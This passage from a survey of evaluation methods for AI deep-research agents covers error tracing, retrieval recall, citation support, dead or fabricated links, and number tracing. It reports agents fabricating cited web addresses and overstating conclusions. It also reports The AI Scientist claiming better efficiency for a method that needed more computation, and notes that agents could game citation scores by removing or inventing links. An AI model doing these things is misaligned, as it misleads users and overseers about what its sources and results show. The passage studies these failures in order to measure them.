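| Neglected evidence | Penalty from 0 to 1 for passing over relevant material | 0.10 (Salesforce) | 0.48 (Grok) |

(The figures for conditions, straying and propagation leave out Grok, whose website didn't show its planning.)

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early errors lead to later ones. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the trajectory. But the table shows that few planned actions rested directly on a hallucination. The chains also include claims that follow logically from earlier false claims, which doesn't prove that one caused the other, since an agent might draw both from the same misleading page.

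The agents also used early search results more than later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant. A poor first search could therefore harm the final result even if the agent carries no false claim into later steps.

### Different agents, different errors

Yu and colleagues also used GPT-5 to label errors of judgement in each trajectory. In search tasks, the errors varied by model and benchmark. On BrowseComp, ineffective queries were the most common problem for both MiroThinker-30B (47 of 100 tasks) and GPT-5-mini (41). On XBench-DS, a test of multi-step web search, GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks and MiroThinker on one. GPT-5-mini still answered 41 of the 100 tasks correctly, but GPT-5 labelled only 19 of its trajectories as free of error, so at least 22 correct answers came from trajectories it had labelled as flawed.

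The two agents tended to make different errors when writing reports. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the request in 51% of its reports and added unsupported material in 25%. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7% and added unsupported material in 80%. The agents differed in both model and harness, so either could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues recommend separate stages for planning, checking and repair, but they didn't test whether this reduces errors.

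### Which component made the mistake?

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors to individual components and then tried to fix them. They studied three open-source systems in which searchers collect material, researchers write notes on it, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

One method compares each component's output with its input. An LLM judge looks for passages in the input that support each sentence of the output. If it finds no support, or only partial support, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If the support comes from material without a citation, the component should not have relied on it. The judge then checks whether the component kept the citations it needed. To trace an error in the final report, the program starts with the orchestrator and works backwards until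 it finds a component that made a mistake.

| System and component | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q, researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent, orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent, reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit, orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit, researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

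In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the errors in final reports were attributed to it. One reason is that many of its notes never reached the report. Another is that the method works backward from the report. If the researcher invents a fact without a citation and the orchestrator repeats it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator for using uncited material and stops there. The orchestrator's share therefore indicates where a check could have stopped the error, which isn't always where the error began.

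The systems also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 95% of those in TrajectoryKit's. Most of AI-Q's other errors were citation faults. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, which may explain the difference.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' unreliable notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant.

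| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality of the reports. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The judge is also imperfect, as it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

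### Does grading steps penalise unusual routes?

A reference plan has the same weakness as the Formula One checklist in the first section. An agent that gets the drivers' points and ages from a single page needs only three steps. If only the first two match the five-step reference plan, its plan score is 2 × 2/(3 + 5), or 0.50. Luo and colleagues' training reward for initial plans would be zero for this plan, because it depends on the number of sub-questions.

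Chen and colleagues accept that a question can have many valid plans, but their score allows only for differences in order and wording. Guo and colleagues say they preferred a clear diagnosis to covering every valid way of working. Some low planning scores on their benchmark may therefore come from sensible plans that don't follow the original paper's outline.

The objection applies much less to *MiroEval*, which doesn't prescribe a route, or to Hirsch and colleagues' method, which checks only whether each component reported its own input correctly. But checking each step can miss an omission. An agent that never considers the drivers' ages could still report all 101 points accurately, with a sound citation for each.

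Evaluators can catch such omissions by specifying the findings an agent needs instead of the steps it must take. For the Formula One question, the agent would have to establish that the race was the 2012 United States Grand Prix and that five of the scoring drivers were older than 28, whether it used one search or five.

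## How is it measured whether an agent found the right evidence?

To establish a finding, an agent first has to reach a document that contains it. Retrieval recall is the share of the relevant documents that the agent found. (Systematic reviewers call this sensitivity.) An agent's recall depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as finding a document.

### Returned, shown, opened or cited

Suppose four pages hold the evidence for the Formula One question: an article about Räikkönen's remark, the 2012 calendar, the race results and a list of drivers' birth dates. An agent's searches return all four pages, and it opens three and cites two. Its recall is 100% for pages returned, 75% for pages opened and 50% for pages cited. It may still answer correctly if the search results included an excerpt with the information it needed from the unopened page.

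Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, recorded these stages separately. Their harness, Pi-Serini, has a search tool that fetches up to 1,000 documents at a time but shows the agent excerpts from only the first five. The agent can then look further down the list or open a document. These are some of the results on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with fixed documents:

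| Model | Relevant documents returned | Shown to the agent | Opened or cited | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same recall for returned documents, but their accuracy differed by 28 points. A relevant document in a list of 1,000 doesn't help an agent that never looks at it. Recall at the later stages doesn't fully predict accuracy either. Claude Opus 4.7 opened or cited fewer of the relevant documents than Haiku but answered more questions correctly, which is possible because an agent rarely needs every relevant document.

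Many studies report recall at only one stage, but *ITER* (2026) reports it separately for the evidence that searches retrieve and the evidence that the agent opens.

### How BrowseComp-Plus separates search from reasoning

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* to separate the search engine's contribution to a score from the model's. It uses a fixed set of documents, with the relevant ones labelled for each question. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question along with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages, marking the supporting passages and searching for missing evidence. 830 of the 1,266 original questions remained.

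Each of these questions has two sets of labeled documents. Evidence documents support some part of the answer, and each question has 6.1 on average. Gold documents are the evidence documents that contain the answer itself, an average of 2.9 per question, though they may not state it explicitly. If the question asks how many papers a researcher has published, a page listing the papers is a gold document even if it doesn't give the total. To make searching harder, the researchers added pages that Google returned for parts of each question, bringing the total to about 100,000 documents.

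An evaluator can now change either the search program or the model while keeping the other fixed. The 2025 tests compared two main kinds of search. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever, in this case Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts texts into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can match a query to a passage that makes the same point in different words.

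Chen and colleagues first tested the search programs without an agent, using the whole question as the query. For a list cut off after k results,

Recall@k = relevant documents in the first k results / all relevant documents.

For evidence documents, BM25 had a Recall@5 of 1.2% and the dense retriever 14.5%. With 1,000 results, BM25's recall rose to 13.7% and the dense retriever's to 76.7%. Another common measure, nDCG, also accounts for the order of the results. A relevant document earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and the sum is divided by the highest possible sum. With ten results, BM25 had an nDCG of 1.6 out of 100 and the dense retriever 20.3.

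Agents do much better than a single search because they can split the question into parts and search again. In these tests, each search showed the agent the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of five documents. Recall is the share of evidence documents that appeared in the search results at any point in the run.

| Model, 2025 | Accuracy with BM25 | Recall with BM25 | Accuracy with dense retriever | Recall with dense retriever |
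|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 3.1% | 10.4% | 7.8% |

Every model did better with the dense retriever. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B all the labelled documents, the models answered 93.5% and 83.3% of the questions correctly, respectively. Both could use the evidence, so most of their failures when they had to search came from not finding it. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average.

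The benchmark leaves out questions for which neither o3 nor the students could assemble complete evidence, which may make it easier than the original. Recall figures are comparable only if they count documents with the same label. *Question's Gambit* (2026) points out that some papers report recall for evidence documents but not for gold documents.

### Is keyword search enough for strong models?

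The 2025 results suggest that keyword search holds agents back, but Hsu and colleagues argue that those tests used BM25 with poor settings and returned too few results. When they re-scored the 2025 runs with their own LLM judge, GPT-5 scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. In Pi-Serini, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with BM25 alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%.

BM25 has one setting for how much repeated words raise a document's score and another for how strongly to correct for the document's length. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. On 100 questions, changing the two settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues chose the new values using questions from the benchmark, which gives Pi-Serini a small advantage, though tuning only two settings leaves little room for overfitting.

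A larger problem is that Pi-Serini changed more than the search settings. Its agents could open whole documents, whereas those in the main 2025 tests saw only the beginning of each one. Chen and colleagues had found that giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. Pi-Serini never ran with a dense retriever, so its results don't show whether one would have improved it further.

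GPT-5's recall figures also can't be compared directly, because the 90.5% in Pi-Serini counts up to 1,000 documents per search, while the 79.0% with the dense retriever counts five. If we count only documents shown to the agent, recall in Pi-Serini is 62.7%. GPT-5 therefore saw less of the evidence in Pi-Serini than with the dense retriever, but still did slightly better.

A separate benchmark supports the idea that agents can make up for a simple search program. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei et al., 2026) compared 13 retrievers on questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. BM25 ranked second to last when only one search was allowed per question. When GPT-5-mini could search without a limit on the number of searches, its answers scored 4.42 out of 5 with BM25 and 4.43 with the retriever that had ranked first. The agent's follow-up queries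 contained specific keywords, which BM25 handles well.

So keyword search is good enough for some strong agents, if they can write precise queries and read beyond the first few excerpts. Hsu and colleagues warn against concluding that BM25 is "enough everywhere", because they tested it on one benchmark and not on multilingual or specialist collections.

Better retrieval still improves results in other work. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) use a dense retriever to find promising passages and a second model to pick the most relevant snippet from each, so the agent has less to read. In November, they reported that CORE had higher accuracy and evidence recall than two other harnesses for every combination of three models and three benchmarks. The largest collection had 553 million documents.

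### How much does finding the key document matter?

Agents that find more evidence usually answer more questions correctly, but easier questions could explain both. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, published in August 2026, controlled for this by comparing agents on the same question. Six agents attempted all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same harness and dense retriever. On questions where only some agents retrieved a gold document, those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

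Question difficulty can't explain this gap, but differences between agents can explain part of it, since an agent that writes good queries may also reason better about the results. When the researchers accounted for recall, the stronger agents' advantage over the weakest one shrank by 56–60%, so 40–44% of it remained.

The study also sorted wrong answers by whether the agent had retrieved a gold document. Five of the six agents had not retrieved one in most of their errors, but 52% of Kimi K2.6's errors came after it had. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of those five, had almost the same accuracy as Kimi K2.6 (68.6% and 69.2%), so a developer couldn't tell from accuracy alone that the two agents need different fixes.

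More searching didn't reliably improve recall. Agents that answered a question correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than agents that got the same question wrong. An agent that can't find the answer has a reason to keep searching, so this difference doesn't show that searching does harm. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, 2026) tracked recall after every search for seven agents on three collections, including a legal one. Recall rose quickly at first, then levelled off as later searches mostly returned documents the agent had already seen.

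### Why a longer list of results may not help

If finding the key document matters so much, showing the agent more results should improve its answers. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested this in November with two small open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron (*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, 2026). Each model attempted 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with five results per search and again with 20. In every run, the conversation already contained a wrong answer to the question.

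| Measure | Change with 20 results | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of gold documents | +8.6 points | 3.4 to 14.0 |
| Runs in which the agent opened a gold document | −1.0 point | −7.0 to 5.0 |
| Accuracy | +0.5 points | −5.0 to 6.0 |

The longer lists contained more gold documents, but the agents didn't open them more often. This is compatible with the August result because the two studies compare different things. In August, an agent that retrieved a gold document had usually written a query good enough to bring it into the top five, so it had probably already worked out part of the question. In November, many of the extra gold documents came from lower in the list, where they could appear without a better query.

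The agents also saw different amounts of each document. In August, each search result included up to 512 tokens of text. Chen and colleagues had found that, for 86.5% of questions, this was enough to include the answer from at least one gold document, so an agent that retrieved a gold document often saw the answer in the search results. In November, the preview was only 500 characters, about a quarter as long, so the agents more often had to open the page.

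An agent can also raise its recall by finding another copy of the same answer, which gives it no new information. According to *From Crawled to Published* (2025), the answer to a typical BrowseComp-Plus question appears in two documents, and some answers appear in as many as ten.

Finally, the November experiment may have been too small to detect a real gain. If an extra 8.6% of questions had gone from a 2.2% to a 73.8% chance of success, accuracy would have risen by about six points. The confidence interval reaches six points, so a smaller but useful improvement is still possible.

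In another test on about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a gold document at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36–46% of these runs. When the researchers put the passage directly in the agent's instructions, accuracy was 57 points higher than in ordinary search for Qwen3.5 and 26 points higher for Nemotron. Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 such runs, and gave no answer. If an evaluation reported only recall, all 19 would count as successful retrieval.

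### When nobody knows all the relevant documents

On the open web, evaluators can't label every document, so they can't calculate recall exactly because they don't know how many relevant documents exist. One solution is to pool the documents that several systems return, have people judge them, and treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant. This favours the systems that contributed to the pool. Suppose ten relevant documents exist and the pool contains eight of them. An agent that finds seven of the eight and nothing else has a measured recall of 88% but a true recall of 70%. A new agent that finds six of the eight and both relevant documents outside the pool has a lower measured recall, 75%, but a higher true recall, 80%.

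Unlabelled documents can cause the same problem in a fixed collection. When Chen and colleagues added millions of web pages to BrowseComp-Plus, the dense retriever's Recall@5 fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages may have been useful, but the calculation treated them all as irrelevant. Part of the decline probably reflected worse retrieval, because Qwen3-32B also answered fewer questions correctly.

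Another solution is to list the facts an agent should find and accept any document that supports them. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) did this for the careers, education and families of 400 politicians, half of them American. Agents proposed facts from their own research, and an LLM judge checked each one against the passages the agent had saved. The supported facts formed the reference list of more than 10,000. The main scores excluded facts already on Wikipedia.

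Most of what the agents reported was correct, but they missed a lot. Grok 4 Fast had a precision of 89% and a recall of 70% for American politicians, and 87% and 62% for the other politicians. When the test also required exact job titles and the right months, recall fell to 45% for the Americans and 40% for the others. For example, the agent found the primary school of Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian minister, by searching in Norwegian, but missed his time as an air force conscript and several advisory roles.

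The list contains only facts that at least one agent found, so true recall is lower than measured if all of the agents missed something. The method also favours the kinds of facts that such agents look for. In a separate check of 2,243 accepted facts, 82 (3.7%) were false. The score comes from the finished biography, so a missing fact may be one that the agent found but left out.

A third approach counts the aspects of a question that the documents cover. For the StackExchange benchmark, specialists divided each question into about four aspects and rated their importance. If w is the weight of an aspect and the weights add up to 1, then

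aspect recall = Σ w over the aspects that at least one retrieved document covers.

Suppose three aspects have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that finds ten documents about the first scores 0.5, while one that finds a single document about each of the first two scores 0.8. Zhao and colleagues also use a version of nDCG that gives less credit for each additional document on the same aspect. The retriever ReasonIR ranked sixth of 13 on the original benchmark but eleventh with the new labels and this measure.

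A related failure is "aspect tunnel vision", in which an agent keeps searching for one part of a question and neglects the rest. In one case, an agent with a two-part question about climate data spent all seven rounds of searching on one part, although it wrote a new query each time. Aspect recall can detect this, but it depends on how the specialists divided the question. A document about an aspect they overlooked gets no credit, and one thin passage can get as much credit as a thorough source.

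### Authority and diversity

A relevant document isn't necessarily reliable. The official results of a Grand Prix and a fan's copy of them are equally relevant to the Formula One question, and both lead to the answer, 46. BrowseComp-Plus labels whether a document supports the answer, not how much authority it has. Zhao and colleagues told their specialists to accept only credible documents, but that minimum standard doesn't distinguish an official record from a decent summary. Evaluators who care about authority need to label it separately, for example by recording whether the source is primary and whether its publisher is in a position to know.

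An evaluator should also measure the diversity of sources by counting independent origins as well as pages. Five newspapers that reprint the same agency report provide five relevant documents but only one origin. Language can also matter, because much of the evidence about politicians outside the United States in *PolitNuggets* was not in English. An agent that searched only in English could find relevant pages but miss most of the local evidence.

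Evaluators should report authority, diversity and recall as separate scores. In a combined score, a wide range of weak sources could make up for a missing official record.

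## Can each claim be traced to a source that supports it?

An agent can find good documents and still cite them for claims they don't support. Citation support means the cited source states or implies the claim. Provenance is the recorded path from the claim back to the passage or data it came from. Most agents don't record that path in full, so graders reconstruct it from the links in the finished report.

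### From a report to a score

Graders usually work through five steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims. "Alonso, 31, scored 15 points and Räikkönen, 33, scored 8" makes four claims, and an error in one age leaves the other three intact.
2. Match each claim to the sources cited for it.
3. Open each link to see whether it works.
4. Check whether the page is relevant, meaning that it covers the same subject as the claim.
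5. Check whether the page supports the claim, including its names, numbers, dates and qualifications.

Suppose a report makes 20 claims and cites one source for each of 16:

| Check | Claims that pass |
|---|---|
| Claims in the report | 20 |
| Has a citation | 16 |
| The link works | 14 |
| The page is relevant | 13 |
| The page supports the claim | 12 |

Two measures summarise the result:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

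share of all claims supported = claims that their citations support / all claims.

If a report makes 20 claims and cites sources for 16 of them, and those sources support 12, citation precision is 12/16, or 75%, but only 12/20, or 60%, of all claims are supported. Citation recall counts only the claims that need a citation. If all 20 need one, recall is also 60%. If two of the four uncited claims only summarize earlier ones, recall is 12/18, or 67%.

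Papers define precision and recall differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation towards precision if the source supports some key points of the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses precision and recall to compare the sources an agent cites with a list of the sources it should have cited, which is closer to retrieval recall.

Du and colleagues use a citation score called FACT alongside their report score, RACE. An LLM judge pairs each cited statement with its web address and merges pairs that take the same fact from the same page. It then reads the page and marks the pair as supported or not. FACT reports citation accuracy, the share of pairs that pass, and effective citations, the average number that pass per task. In the 2025 results, Perplexity's agent had an accuracy of 90.2% with 31 effective citations, and Gemini Deep Research had 81.4% with 111. FACT checks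 only statements that have a link, so an agent could raise its accuracy by removing the citations from doubtful claims.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) compares every statement in a report with every source the report lists, whether or not the statement cites it. In its worked example, four of the report's seven citations are accurate, but only one of the six relevant statements has no support from any listed source. Another statement cites the wrong source but is supported by a different listed source, so an editor could fix it by changing the citation.

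Their results, from August 2025, should be treated with caution. GPT-5's research agent had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source. But for three of the seven systems compared, the published shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, which would be unlikely if the program had measured the two separately.

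### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked links, relevance and support for 14 models with web search, using 130 research questions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
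| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, the links nearly always lead to a page about the right subject, so readers can easily miss that the support is weak.

Support also fell as two of the models searched more, while links and relevance stayed above 92%:

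| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible cause is that agents cite pages they have barely read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both relied mostly on search results. When Chaganti showed a small model running on a laptop 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%.

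The method may also exaggerate the decline. If a passage ends with a citation, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so earlier sentences can be marked unsupported because of a link meant only for the last one. The judge also checks each source separately, so a sentence that combines two sources may be marked unsupported by both. Deeper searches probably produce more of these sentences.

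### Can small models verify citations?

Checking every citation with a large model is expensive. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight LLM judges on a report covering 25 subjects. They altered about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models then labelled each of the 624 claim-citation pairs for relevance and support, and a person reviewed the labels.

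The cheaper judges performed well. GPT-5-mini was the best at judging relevance, with an F1 score of 0.91. Scores for judging support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to rank the judges reliably. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

The judges' main weakness was strictness. They caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change, but rejected 18–47% of the claims that the source did support. Errors like these can make an agent look much worse than it is. Suppose 65% of an agent's citations support their claims, and the judge rejects 30% of the good citations and accepts 5% of the bad ones. The measured support is then

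0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.47, or 47%.

That is close to GPT-5.4's score in the table of 14 models. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge against people, so the judge's error rates may be lower. The strictness test also used a single report, in which sources supported only 18% of the claims. Two of the eight judges had helped to label that report.

Chaganti used even smaller verifiers that only classify whether one text implies another. Showing the agent more of each source raised the support scores from two of these verifiers, which came from different model families. Changing the pass mark altered the scores but not this conclusion. Small verifiers are therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of an agent, but people need to check any reported level of support.

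### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether cited pages exist by requesting each address and looking up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classes a failed address as stale if the archive has a copy and as fabricated if it doesn't.

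Ten models and agents current in 2025 fabricated 3–13% of the addresses they cited, and 5–18% of the addresses failed to open because they were either fabricated or stale. Gemini Deep Research had the highest fabrication rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, and most of its dead links were stale. The archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some of the "fabricated" addresses may have been real.

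These failures undermine any support measure that covers only the pages a grader can open. In the 20-claim example, leaving out the two dead links raises precision from 12/16, or 75%, to 12/14, or 86%. An agent that invented addresses for its weakest claims would score higher under this rule. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of addresses because the page was missing or behind a paywall.

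Rao and colleagues say that Du and colleagues' benchmark also assumes that graders can retrieve the cited pages. If so, Gemini Deep Research's 81.4% accuracy applies only to citations with working links. In Rao and colleagues' test, 81.5% of its links worked, so its accuracy over all citations would be 0.814 × 0.815, or 66%. This is a rough estimate because Rao and colleagues counted web addresses, while Du and colleagues counted statements.

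Evaluators could reasonably leave out pages behind a paywall, since those pages may well support the claim. They can avoid guessing by reporting supported, unsupported and unopened citations separately.

The rate of dead links also depends on how the agent searches and how the grader tests the links. About 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in Rao and colleagues' test on expert questions, compared with 1% in Onweller and colleagues' test. Developers can remove most of these failures by giving the agent a tool that checks links. When Rao and colleagues did this with three models, the share of confirmed dead links fell from as much as 16% to below 1% for each. Another 10–20% of links gave no clear result, often because the site blocked automated visitors.

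### Supported claims can still be false

If a fan site wrongly gives Räikkönen 10 points for the 2012 United States Grand Prix, and an agent repeats the figure and cites the site, the agent's claim is supported but false. If the agent gives the correct 8 points but cites a page that only describes the circuit, the claim is true but unsupported. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they don't assess whether answers are right.

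Chaganti's experiment shows that sources can support an agent's claims equally often even when the agent draws on less complete evidence. One version of the agent received papers that an expert had cited on the question, and another received the results of its own search. When each saw 1,500 characters per source, the sources supported 58% of the cited claims in both versions. But the version that did its own search cited only 40% of the expert's sources, compared with 60% for the other.

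*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. Reliability depends on the field. In law, for example, a court decision may support a claim but no longer be valid (see the section on legal research).

### Uncited claims and claims that need several sources

Precision doesn't count claims without a citation. In Chaganti's tests, 51–64% of sentences had no citation, though some were introductions or transitions, which don't need one. *DEEPRUBRIC* has a judge decide which uncited sentences state a specific fact, result, number or comparison, and gives each of those a recall of zero. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured support across all claims in chatbots' answers and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only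 30–46% of cases.

Some claims need more than one source. The claim "Five drivers older than 28 scored 46 points" requires both the race results and the drivers' dates of birth. A judge that reads each page separately will reject both citations, although together they prove the claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the same prompt to test each source alone and all of them together.

A grader must check whether the sources together support the conclusion, as well as each of its parts. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report claiming that three techniques, used together, would keep a large AI model fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computing time in some settings, but none included a test of the combination. A grader that split the claim into three and checked each part could miss that the conclusion was unsupported.

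### Contradictions that a report leaves out

One source can support a claim while another source in the same report contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks every claim against every document and labels it as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, each of a response's six claims has at least one supporting document, so an ordinary support score is 100%, but other documents contradict four of the claims.

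They also gave three models 100 contested questions with documents on both sides. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and asking for a balanced answer changed this share by less than two percentage points. The method gives every document equal weight, so a fringe website can create as much conflict as an official report.

Singha Roy and colleagues measure a related fault, claim smoothing, in which a conclusion goes further than its evidence. One model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge then scores the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Across four sets of questions, 85–93% of the main conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, compared with 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna with web search. The true shares may be lower,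 because a human annotator who reviewed a sample of the claims the judge flagged agreed with the judge on only 62% of them.

The researchers then gave two agents the full text of their sources and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of flagged claims fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Giving them only the full text or only the instruction helped much less.

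### Tracing a number

A number can appear in the cited document and still be the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked agents 540 questions about American company filings. One was how many shares the Point72 group of investment firms held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the number held by one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645.

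*NumTrace* gives each number three verdicts. The value check asks whether the agent copied or calculated the number correctly. The binding check asks whether it refers to the right thing, and the support check asks whether an authoritative source backs both the number and its meaning. For the 256 shares, the binding check looks like this:

| Part of the meaning | What the agent claimed | What the source showed |
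|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Point72 group | One member firm |
| Concept | Take-Two shares held | The same |
| Period | End of 2022 | The same |
| Unit | Shares | The same |
| Scope | The whole group | A single firm |

The value check passes because the agent copied 256 correctly. The binding check fails because the agent attached the number to the wrong entity and scope, and the support check fails because the source doesn't give a group total. Searching the document for "256" would miss the error. Comparing the answer with the reference would catch it but wouldn't show its cause.

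For a calculated number, the grader traces every input. Suppose a company's revenue was $400 million for the year, $190 million for the first six months and $290 million for the first nine. Its fourth-quarter revenue was therefore $110 million. An agent that subtracts the six-month figure gets $210 million. The value check passes because the agent copied both inputs and did the arithmetic correctly, but binding fails because the six-month figure covers the wrong period.

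Across all questions, 95–99% of the three agents' scored numbers passed the value check and 85–95% passed the binding check. On questions about group holdings, about 91% passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check, though these questions covered only nine groups. There were also unit errors. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as $0.54 million.

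The grader also made mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 types of fault in it, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to its answers. A financial analyst later reviewed 14 group holdings that the corrected grader had passed and judged 11 wrong, so even the low scores on group questions may be too high.

### What would make a report auditable?

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should record provenance as they work. Its example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. The system tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks, found a method that was more accurate but needed 23% more computation, and still reported better efficiency. Independent reviewers spent hours tracing the code and logs to find out what had happened.

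Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures. The example column applies them to the 20-claim report, assuming that each of its 16 citations has a complete record and that its sources disagree on four points:

| Property | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims | 16/20 = 80% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source implies the claim / all citations | 12/16 = 75% |
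| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts that the report mentions / all conflicts between its sources | 1/4 = 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 3 minutes |

Their central requirement is that checking a report must take far less effort than producing it. The reviewer should need only the report, the recorded path and the cited sources, without repeating experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs. At three minutes a claim, checking the example report takes an hour. That is longer than the ten minutes an agent might take to produce it, but far shorter than the two days of research by hand. The comparison with research by hand is the useful one for a user deciding whether the agent saves work.

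The proposal sets out a framework for measurement but doesn't test it on a range of agents. Contradiction transparency requires a list of all the conflicts between sources, which is about as hard to compile as a list of all relevant documents. An agent could also write a path afterwards that doesn't reflect how it reached the claim. Comparing the path with the trajectory would help to expose this, and Hirsch and colleagues have shown how to trace citation errors to individual components. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources in the path, to avoid having to time experts. By that count, a claim with one citation to a 300-page document would look easy to check, even if the citation gave no page number.

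## How should limits on compute and cost be set and reported?

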